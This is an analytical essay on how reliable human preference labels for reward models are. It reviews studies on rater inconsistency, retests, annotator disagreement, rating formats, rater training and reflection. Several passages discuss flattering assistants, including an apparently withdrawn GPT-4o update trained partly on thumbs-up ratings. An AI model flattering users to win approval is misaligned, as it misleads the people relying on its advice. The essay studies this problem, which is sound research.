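A rater who notices that some prompts within a theme are worse than others gets a higher ratio than one who doesn't, even though a low ratio is supposed to indicate stable preferences. The made-up example below has five privacy prompts, ordered from mildest to worst, and five harmless prompts on another theme.

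| Rater | Privacy prompts | Harmless prompts | Mean score | Ratio for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.69 |

The strict rater looks more consistent only because she gives every privacy prompt the maximum score, so her scores on them don't vary. Both raters might repeat their own scores exactly next week. Dividing by a rater's overall variance corrects for someone who scores every prompt between 90 and 100, but not for someone who gives the maximum to every privacy prompt.

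Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios, and concluded that unstable raters are more permissive. The strict rater in the example would produce the same result even if no one were unstable, so raters who score near the top of the scale may look consistent because of how the ratio is calculated.

The 18.6% figure also appears to add together the results of two separate comparisons. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with drawing panels from all raters, using only raters with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only raters with high ratios changed it on 11. Removing the inconsistent raters, which leaves those with low ratios, thus changed 11.3% of verdicts. The two counts sum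 to 28, which is 18.7% of the prompts.

Some of these verdicts would probably have changed with any other selection of raters. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, and small panels are unreliable on those. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. To isolate the effect of inconsistency, the researchers would have to compare their result with the number of verdicts that change when they keep a random half of the raters.

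### Replies to objections

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that statistical models can already allow for unreliable raters, for example by estimating how noisy each one is. They agree that such models exist, but reply that a noise estimate doesn't distinguish a rater with no preference from one whose preference depends on the wording. They add that the noise leans towards permissive harm scores. The first reply holds up, because a developer should discard the rating if the rater has no preference, but rewrite the question if the preference depends on the wording. The second reply is much weaker because it depends on the inconsistency ratio.

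In principle, the objection that errors average out over many labels fails for errors with a common cause. If most raters mistakenly find a phrase alarming, for instance, adding more raters will not correct the mistake.

Inattention is perhaps the most obvious alternative explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that they persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. But a rater can pass an attention check and still rate a reply to "Hello" carelessly an hour later. Careless raters would also be most likely to contradict themselves on the dullest content, so the variation with content doesn't rule out inattention.

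They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she doesn't just remember her first answer. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference data, or whether removing inconsistent ratings would improve a reward model.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, included a proper retest. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two new responses to each. A model had written one response with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. Participants said which response they would rather receive and whether it was much better or only slightly better.

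Ten of the participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a single label matches a participant's settled preference, if they have one.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Agreement | Estimated accuracy of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 71% |
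| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 80% |

The estimate assumes that each label matches the settled preference with probability *q*, independently of the other. The two labels then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An agreement of 0.68 gives a *q* of 0.8. This is slightly too low, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, and the researchers counted that as a disagreement. The extra option also means that chance agreement would be below 50%. In the main study 18% of answers were ties, so someone who answered at random in those proportions would have picked the same side again about 41% of the time.

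A reward model can still perform fairly well when one label in five is wrong at random, as Wu's experiment with flipped labels showed, but errors that cluster in close calls do far more damage. Participants here changed their minds more often about slight preferences, which is the first direct evidence from people rather than models that errors cluster this way. The evidence is weak because, with so few comparisons, the gap between 59% and 74% could be due to chance.

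Agreement may be lower in ordinary labelling. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than an annotator reading a stranger's prompt. The researchers had also selected pairs of responses that differed greatly. On the other hand, some participants may have changed their answers because they found both responses equally good.

The retest can't reveal how far the labels depended on the choice set, because participants saw the same two responses both times.

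### When raters disagree with one another

Datasets with several raters per pair are much more common than datasets with repeats. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two multi-rater datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

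They then read samples of the divergent pairs and noted what might have divided the annotators. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common ones:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
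| Factual errors or other faults | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair from MultiPref, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could prefer either response.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than noise. The retest is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. If all annotators had the same preference about every pair, and each label matched it 80% of the time, four annotators would still be divided on 59% of pairs, more than Zhang and colleagues observed. The annotators in MultiPref may have been more reliable than that, and the definition of divergence excludes pairs with only slight preferences. Still, the amount of disagreement alone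 can't show that people want different things.

The list of causes has a similar weakness, because Zhang and colleagues inferred them from the text without asking the annotators, and looked only at divergent pairs. Responses may differ in length just as often when annotators agree. The better evidence for differences in taste is that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Confirming this would require asking the same annotators again. If their differences are a matter of taste, each should make the same choice as before.

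Ordinary reward models don't detect disagreement between annotators, whatever its cause. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined scores rated the preferred response 1.57 points higher than the other when annotators agreed and 1.34 points higher when they strongly disagreed. Using the gap between scores to guess which pairs divided annotators would be no more accurate than chance.

Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed about and one that they didn't, the best of these models would identify the disputed pair 62 to 65% of the time. A developer could use such a model to find pairs that need another look. It would not show whether the annotators disagreed because of taste, an unclear prompt or an error that some of them missed, and each of these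 would need to be handled differently.

### Length and formatting in scores and votes

Kirk and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the score of every response in PRISM from its style and whether it was a refusal. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Participants gave higher scores to longer replies, numbered lists and replies that ended with a question, such as "Would you like to know more?". They gave lower scores to replies with line breaks or phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and marked outright refusals down even more.

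The figure probably understates how much length influences ordinary labels. Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the scores, so participants never compared 53 words with 356. Opposite preferences can also cancel out in an average if some raters always choose the longer response and others always choose the shorter one.

Ratings also depend on who votes and what they ask about. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM scores and to votes from Arena, the public site for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while some small open models, such as Zephyr, did significantly better. Arena voters asked more about coding and other practical tasks, whereas PRISM encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Even within PRISM, Zephyr ranked high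 in conversations about controversial subjects but lower when people could talk about anything. PRISM and Arena also differ in other ways, such as the number of responses on screen, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

Arena votes have one advantage over most paid labels. The two answers being compared usually come from different models, so they are more likely to differ in a feature such as flattery.

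### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A user who gives a thumbs-up is doing separate evaluation, rating one response without seeing an alternative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses that used participants' personal details with plain responses that didn't. When participants saw the two side by side, they preferred the personal response 39% of the time and the plain one 42% of the time. When the model had instructions to use personal details wherever possible, they preferred the personal response 35% of the time and the plain one 49%. Many users of an assistant with memory never see the plain version, so some of them presumably approve of replies that they would reject in a comparison, although the study didn't collect single ratings to test this.

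OpenAI trained the withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on such ratings. A user who liked a flattering reply could not see the franker one that the earlier model might have given. The trial before launch probably had the same weakness. Users normally talk to one version at a time, so they cannot directly compare the new version with the old one, and their approval shows that they found the new one pleasant to use. The expert testers who had doubts may have had an advantage because they knew how earlier versions behaved.

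This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI did not blame user feedback alone. Even a user who saw both replies might have chosen the flattering one. The episode is therefore equally consistent with missing alternatives inflating approval and with people simply enjoying praise.

Thumbs ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. Suppose a warm assistant and a blunt one each have 1,000 users, and 700 of each are satisfied. Users who have just been praised may be more inclined to give praise back, so suppose 6% of the warm assistant's satisfied users press thumbs-up, compared with 2% of the blunt one's. Among dissatisfied users, 3% press thumbs-down for either assistant. The warm assistant then gets 42 thumbs up and 9 down (82% approval), and the blunt one gets 14 up and 9 down (61%). A developer who trained on this feedback would make the assistant warmer, even though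 users were equally satisfied with both.

### What random assignment would add

Preference labels and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can't show what a rater would have said if she had seen other options, because each record contains only the options she had. Comparing people who have seen different options doesn't solve this, because they may differ in other ways. Users who have tried several assistants may rate flattery lower than newcomers do, but they may have tried several because they were hard to please. People who ask for a second reply before they rate the first are probably already unhappy with the first.

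PRISM partly gets around this problem. Participants didn't choose which models replied in the opening turn, and Kirk and colleagues treat the models a participant never saw as missing at random. A researcher could check whether one model's opening replies scored lower when the other models on the screen were strong. This would measure how much the other replies affect a score. The researcher would have to leave out later turns, in which participants saw only the model they had scored highest, and account for slow or failed models, which Kirk and colleagues removed from the screen.

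A developer could test whether seeing an alternative changes users' approval of a reply by showing a random half of them a second reply before they rate the first. If approval of the first reply were lower in that half than in the other, seeing the second reply would be the cause. The developer would still have to ask those users whether they stand by the judgement made with the alternative or the one made without it.

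## Trials of changing what raters are shown, taught and asked

Besides showing users a second reply, developers collecting labels can put many responses on the screen, teach raters how to judge, reword the question, let raters express doubt, or state what the user needs the answer for. Researchers have tried all of these, but mostly with simulated robots, simple games and language models as judges.

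### Ranking several responses at once

A rater who ranks several responses sees more alternatives than one who compares two, and her ranking also yields more labels. Split into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a ranking of *K* responses gives

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Nine responses take a little over twice as long to read as four but produce six times as many pairs.

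Those 36 pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgements. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the label "A over C" follows. In a ranking of nine, the eight choices between neighbours determine the other 28. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries no more information than 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers.

A single mistake in a ranking can also make several comparisons wrong. Suppose the café rater believes the false takings figure in response A and ranks that response first out of nine when it belongs last. All eight pairs that include A are then wrong for the same reason. A developer who treats them as eight independent judgements will be far too confident in the result.

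A longer list of responses doesn't guarantee variety. Nine samples from a flattering assistant give 36 pairs but no evidence of how much raters like flattery, because all nine are flattering. Zhang, Milli and colleagues came closer to solving this by offering people three responses written to represent diverse values, although those responses differed in cultural outlook rather than in bluntness or warmth. To test the effect of seeing different designs, a developer could have one group of raters rank four responses from a single assistant, and another group rank two of those four alongside two responses from differently designed assistants. The developer would then check whether the groups ranked the two shared responses differently.

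### Comparing groups of robot videos

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave raters an overview of everything a simulated robot had tried. A circular chart sorts short videos, ideally fewer than 200, into clusters of similar movements. The rater picks two clusters, watches their videos side by side, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the behaviour she wants. Lines on the chart mark the comparisons she has made and suggest others for which the predictions of three small reward models differ. The chart hides the models' predicted scores so that they don't influence her.

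If a rater prefers a group of eight videos to a group of five, her answer implies 40 pairwise labels. The program samples only eight of them, just enough for every video to appear at least once. When the researchers used all the pairs, the robot often got stuck in a mediocre way of moving.

The variety of comparisons matters as well as their number. A robot that learns only that standing is better than lying down will stand still. To learn to walk, it also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward versus lying still.

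The paper's main result is that the robots' final reward was 69% higher than with pairwise comparison, averaged on a normalised scale across six tasks with simulated raters. The gain was about 1% on two tasks and 68% for a one-legged hopping robot, while a walking robot earned more than six times as much reward. The simulated raters chose their groups by true average reward, which assumes that a person could recognise it by watching.

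Part of the gain came from more labels, since the simulated raters produced 690 pairs on average with the new method and 400 with the old one. When Kompatscher and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of pairs, the new method's lead was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08). A version in which an algorithm chose the groups did worse than pairwise comparison under the same limit. Grouping therefore helped only when it produced more labels or when the rater chose a good spread of comparisons.

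Ten people who work with reinforcement learning also tried both methods, spending 21 minutes on each. The task was to teach the hopping robot to move to the right, with height as a tie-breaker. The group method produced 87% more pairs than pairwise comparison, and 10.8% of its pairs contradicted the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison. The robot's average reward was 61% higher with the group method, but with so few people this could be due to chance. Participants rated the group method as more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and one of the most successful participants found it more mentally demanding.

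Both parts of the study measured recovery of a known quality order, because the researchers had defined good movement in advance. Neither part tested whether seeing the whole range of behaviour changes what people want. The experiment with one or three paper thermostats came closer to that question.

Comparing groups of replies could nevertheless help raters recognise a design, which a longer ranking of replies to one prompt can't do. A developer could show a flattering assistant's replies to eight café plans of varying quality next to a blunt assistant's replies to the same eight. However, reading sixteen replies of 200 words each would take about 13 minutes at an ordinary speed, whereas a person can watch several short robot videos at once. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their chart would scale to language models.

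### Teaching raters a rule for judging

Developers usually pick a formula to interpret people's choices and hope that it fits. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead influenced people to choose as the formula assumes.

Participants played a delivery game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move loses a point, or two on brick. Collecting a coin earns 1 point, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. After learning these values, participants compared pairs of short routes, most of which stopped before the end of the game. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules for choosing the better route: the score rule, which favours the route with more points so far, or the regret rule, which favours the route that falls less far short of the best possible play. The rules conflict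 when, for example, one route picks up a coin and the other gets closer to the destination.

The researchers tried three interventions:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each route's score or regret, without any instruction to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised choosing by it, with feedback. In a follow-up, they learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different rewards.
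- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for the score rule) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for the regret rule).

The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule.

| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention / control) | Match in control group | Match after intervention |
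|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Score | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question reworded | Score | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
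| Question reworded | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect, but a developer can't do this in practice because the numbers depend on the values she is trying to learn. Training also worked in the original game, but only the score rule carried over to the new game, possibly because regret is harder to calculate and people were tired. Participants who had learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused. They also had less room to improve, since the control group already followed that rule fairly closely.

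The training results partly reflect a change of question. Trained participants answered "which path has the highest score so far?" or a similar question about the best possible final score, while the control group said which path they preferred. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the different question.

Rewording the question took the least effort but was the least reliable method, with a significant effect only for the score rule. In another follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer them towards a third rule, based on expected outcomes, but their choices moved significantly towards the regret rule instead. A developer who rewords a question therefore has to check how raters interpret the new wording.

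Training took about twice as long as the ordinary task, and the researchers paid $7.50 per person for it, compared with $3.75 in the wording experiment. They discarded answers from 19 of the 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment, mostly because those people failed comprehension or attention checks. The effects are less certain than the *p* values suggest, because the remaining groups were small and the statistical tests treated each person's roughly 50 choices as separate observations.

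#### Does training distort the preference?

One objection is that raters shouldn't be trained to fit the model, because the model is supposed to describe them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave people's underlying values alone and change only how people turn those values into choices. No formula predicts people's choices perfectly, so a developer can reduce the mismatch by changing either the formula or the way people choose. She may also prefer a formula that describes people less well if it lets her learn their values from fewer labels.

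This reply holds for the delivery game, where everyone knew what a coin was worth. Asking which route has the higher score is like asking for a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. But a rater of business advice may still be working out how much she values frankness, so training her to reward encouragement could create the preference the developer meant to measure.

Even in the game, people who had learned the score rule followed it while only partly agreeing with it. They rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), compared with 6.3 among people who had learned the regret rule. Both groups' choices matched their rule equally often, so how closely people follow a rule is a poor measure of whether they endorse it.

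Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward models to the choices and counted how often a vehicle trained on the fitted model played almost perfectly. Most interventions helped by this test, which measures recovery of known values. But training people in the score rule made the results worse in the original game, even though people followed the rule much more closely. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, since the score accumulated so far doesn't always reveal which values produced it.

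The two rules can also complement each other. The paper notes that score-based choices show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret-based choices show that buying a ticket is a mistake. A developer could ask the café rater which reply would please the owner more today, and then which would leave her better off in a year. Both answers would be true, provided the developer recorded which question each one answered.

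These methods matter most for long conversations, since both rules usually give the same verdict on two complete answers to a single prompt.

### Letting raters express doubt

In the main training experiment, participants could answer "can't tell". The control group chose this 27 times in 500, people who learned the regret rule 9 times, and people who learned the score rule 3 times. The researchers left these answers out of their analysis, as developers often do. The answers may still be informative, because raters can hesitate for several reasons.

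*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions from vague ones. An instruction is ambiguous if it doesn't give enough context to work out what the speaker meant. The café owner's question "Is it any good?" is ambiguous because she may want a verdict or some encouragement. An instruction is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The word "helpful" on a rating form is vague in the same way.

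In both cases a rater may find two answers reasonable, but a forced choice makes her pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting her pick every answer she considers reasonable. These answers form her response set.

Suppose a form asks whether response C, which bluntly tells the café owner to find a cheaper site, is rude. A rater could defend "yes" because C opens with bad news and offers no encouragement, or "no" because C insults nobody and the warning may save the owner money. The table shows how two groups of 100 raters might answer.

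| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Say "yes" in a forced choice | Include "yes" in their response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

If *f* is the share of undecided raters who pick "yes" when they have to choose, then

$$P(\text{yes in a forced choice}) = P(\text{only yes}) + f \cdot P(\text{both})$$

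In group 2, *f* is one half, so the forced choice gives 10 + 20 = 30, as in group 1. The developer can't tell the groups apart, although half of group 2 would accept that C is rude and fewer than a third of group 1 would. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't help, because the developer knows neither *f* nor the number of undecided raters. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if raters make no mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for every possible response set. Here, it would be enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

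A tie button in a pairwise comparison doesn't record why the rater chose neither response. A rater who presses it for responses A and B could mean that they are equally good, that A is better for someone who wants encouragement and B for someone making a plan, or that she knows too little about cafés to judge. The developer should give A and B similar scores in the first case, find out what the user wanted in the second, and ask someone with more expertise in the third.

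This kind of merging occurred in Civil Comments, a dataset about toxic language that Guerdan and colleagues used. The published data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to guess how many people in this combined category would also have accepted "toxic". They then compared five language models as substitutes for human raters. The usual method chooses a model by its agreement with the majority's forced choice. When the researchers assumed that 30% would also have accepted "toxic", this method picked a model that made the same allow-or-block decisions as the human raters for 55% of comments. Another model would have matched them for 84%.

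The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Automated judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. This result is about selecting judges, so it doesn't show that response sets produce better reward models.

Giving raters options for expressing doubt may also save money. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form that covered every response set worked as well as three ratings per item on a form that didn't. The simulated raters had a fixed response set that they would always give if they were careful, so the simulations tested whether researchers could recover a known answer. Real raters might use "maybe" to avoid thinking. A developer could check for this by asking the same people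 again later, since someone who really finds both answers reasonable should give that answer both times.

### Stating the purpose before asking

When the better response depends on the user's purpose, the developer can also tell the rater what that purpose is. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built a dataset of such cases for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the effect on pizza sales. The first is better if she is writing for a nutrition class and the second if she is entering a business competition, so a rater can't pick the better one without knowing her purpose.

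The researchers borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic, because a further fact about the user could reverse them. This may help explain why annotators in some datasets agree on only about 65% of pairs. But only about a fifth of the disputed pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined had a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation, so stating the purpose would leave many disagreements unresolved.

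An unstated purpose can also mislead a reward model when every rater answers sensibly. Suppose that 70% of raters imagine a café owner who is only daydreaming, and for her they value the warm response A 1 point above the blunt response C. The other 30% imagine an owner who is about to sign a lease, and for her they value C 4 points above A. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of labels that favour A is

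$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.52$$

The reward model therefore scores A slightly higher than C. But if 70% of real users are daydreaming and 30% are about to sign, C is better on average, because A's average advantage over C is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The labels understate how much the choice matters to the owner with the lease. If the form stated the purpose, the developer could learn both preferences and decide how to weigh them.

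Pitis and colleagues show that knowing the purpose splits the reward model's error into two parts. If Δ is the true gap in value between two responses, Δ̂ the model's estimate, *c* the real purpose and *ĉ* the one the model assumes, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Part of the error would remain even if the model knew the purpose, and the rest comes from guessing the wrong purpose. A developer can reduce the error from wrong guesses by asking users what they want, without collecting more preference labels.

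GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which has more than 20,000 cases. Each appears in two versions, one with a short criterion (such as "considers the economic impact") and one with a scenario about the user. When people judged 100 samples of each version, they agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. This measures how well people recover a known order, but the researchers didn't have a comparison group judge the same samples without a stated purpose. The check therefore shows that people can use a stated purpose, but not how much stating one would improve ordinary labels.

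Most of the paper tests models. Without a purpose, they did no better than chance, as the design intended. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% with criteria and 75% with scenarios. The researchers also trained a small reward model on this kind of data, and it reached 99% and 96%. However, models sometimes failed to apply the purpose. Before this training, the small model still matched people's ordinary preferences on 65% of pairs from Chatbot Arena when the instructions asked for deliberately bad answers. The training reduced this to 52%, but a model that followed the instructions would have scored close to zero.

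The benefit was much smaller on real preferences when no one had stated the purpose. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the purpose behind each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. Accuracy rose to 91% when GPT-4 could see which response the voter had chosen, but this is partly circular because the guessed purpose could then contain the answer.

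A rater could face the same circularity. The researchers note that, in the extreme case, the context could name the preferred response, which would make predicting the preference trivial. A criterion such as "checks the owner's figures" comes close to naming the preferred café response because it specifies which quality should decide the choice, so whoever writes the criterion determines the label. A scenario leaves more of the judgement to the rater. For example, "the owner will sign a lease tomorrow" gives her a reason to look for the rent calculation but doesn't require her to reward it.

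A good scenario doesn't let raters compare a response they aren't shown. A rater who knows about the lease but sees only the flattering A and the generic checklist B may well choose B, and the developer won't learn how much better the rater would have found C.

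## Trials of deliberation and reflection before judging

Even a rater who knows the café owner's purpose may decide in a minute or two, based on whatever she notices first. A developer could have her think the judgement through beforehand, either alone (reflection) or in conversation with other raters (deliberation).

Taking longer to judge could improve a rater's label in several ways. She might recall something she had neglected, such as the staff the owner will have to pay. She might learn a fact, such as the correct takings, or hear a reason she hadn't considered, for example that praise means little from an assistant that praises every plan. Or she might notice that she is contradicting herself, because ten minutes earlier she marked down the same flattery in a comment on an essay. Reflection can remind her of the staff or expose the contradiction, but to learn a fact she never knew,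 she needs a source or another person who knows it.

### A dialogue about respectful behaviour

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had people talk with a language model before labelling. In their first study, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo watched recordings of a simulated agent picking apples on a small grid, where four agents each own an orchard. They had to decide whether the agent behaved respectfully. The dialogue ran like this:

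1. The program sorts many recordings into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the participant a typical one from each. She says whether the agent is respectful and explains why in one to three sentences.
2. The language model guesses which features she is going by and lists others she could consider. In an example from Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, it guesses that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests two more features: picking up garbage and stealing apples.
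3. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter to her. If her view has changed, she can judge the first recordings again.
4. The program finds the recording whose label it is least sure of and asks her to explain that one too.

A language model then reads the whole conversation and predicts how she would judge new recordings, so it serves as her personal reward model.

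This procedure partly deals with missing alternatives. The clusters show the participant a range of behaviour, and the suggested features can introduce behaviour that is in none of the recordings. Blair and colleagues give this as one reason for suggesting features.

After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 recordings. A second study with nine people used the same procedure for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table shows how often different reward models predicted a participant's labels correctly. In the apple study, each figure is the average of the accuracy on respectful recordings and the accuracy on disrespectful ones, so guessing would score 50%.

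| What the reward model learned from | Apple study | Car study |
|---|---|---|
| The reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples with explanations, but no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| 30 plain labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 plain labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue beat the version without reflection in both studies, although with nine people the second result is borderline (*p* = 0.05). Plain labels did much better in the car study, where people agreed more about what was right. There, 30 labels took about 7 minutes and the dialogue took 18. The dialogue was worth the extra time in the apple study, where participants meant different things by "respectful". One looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and three others each used seven features.

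The studies can't show whether the dialogue improved people's labels, because every participant labelled after it and Blair and colleagues used those labels as the standard of accuracy. The language model's predictions may have improved only because it had more text about each person.

The suggestions could also have created the preferences that the model then predicted. In interviews, several participants said that the suggested features had led them to revise their idea of respect. A participant who had forgotten about garbage might be glad of the reminder, but another might start marking agents down for ignoring it only because the program suggested it. The model's predictions would improve in both cases.

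### Prompts to reflect and known biases

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that runs experiments on decisions, tested reflection on a much larger sample in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of short scenarios. One group had no AI help, a second could consult a language model, and a third had to send the model at least one message before answering. A fourth group had to consult a version of the model that BIT had instructed to withhold answers and encourage reflection.

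One scenario tested for a decoy effect. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125. The decoy made the combined subscription more popular when people had to consult the ordinary model, but not when they had no AI help. With two options, the model could warn that the expensive one was there to distort the choice. With three, it could identify the decoy and still recommend the combined subscription because it was obviously better than the decoy.

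BIT's commentary mentions no such increase for the reflective group. But people without AI help showed no decoy effect, so there was none for reflection to remove. The scenario is better evidence that a rater who asks an assistant for advice can show a context effect she would not have shown on her own.

On questions with a defensible right answer, advice worked better than reflection. For example, having already paid the full price for a hotel room made people more reluctant to give it up for a better, free one. It raised the share who kept the room by 29 percentage points without AI help and by 16 points with the ordinary model. The reduction in this effect was not significant in the reflective group. Giving a rater an argument she is missing seems to work better than asking her to look for it.

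Reflection made people more consistent on a pair of moral dilemmas. In one, Denise can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, Frank can stop the train by pushing a man in front of it. People usually accept the first and reject the second. Among those who read about Denise first, the gap in acceptance was significantly smaller in the reflective group. BIT suggests that the model made people think about what the two cases have in common.

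Consistency is an improvement only if the cases really are alike. As BIT points out, a follower of Kant would say that pushing the man uses him as a means, while diverting the train does not. A person who dropped this distinction under questioning would give more consistent answers but might endorse them less. The same could happen to a rater who wants warmth in a crisis and bluntness about a business plan, if a chatbot treats those preferences as contradictory.

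Participants in the reflective group were also less likely to finish (65%, compared with 94% of those without AI help), probably because they had to type messages and wait for replies. Those who stayed may have been more patient to begin with, so the groups may not have been comparable. When BIT removed the model and gave everyone new scenarios at the end of the session, the groups no longer differed significantly on decoys or sunk costs.

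### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

Asking people to give reasons before they rate can make their ratings agree less with experts'. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

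Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their liking to fit them. A student who never cared much about lumps may still write about them because they are easier to describe than flavour.

A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues judged students' choices of posters by their own later satisfaction, which avoids the objection that students need not like what experts like. Each student chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture. Those who had first analysed the reasons for their preferences chose the humorous posters more often than the others did, and were less happy with their choice when the researchers contacted them some weeks later.

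Later work suggests that the harm from giving reasons depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic found in 2000 that it made people worse at judging how likeable advertisements were, consistent with the jam study, but better at estimating factual quantities.

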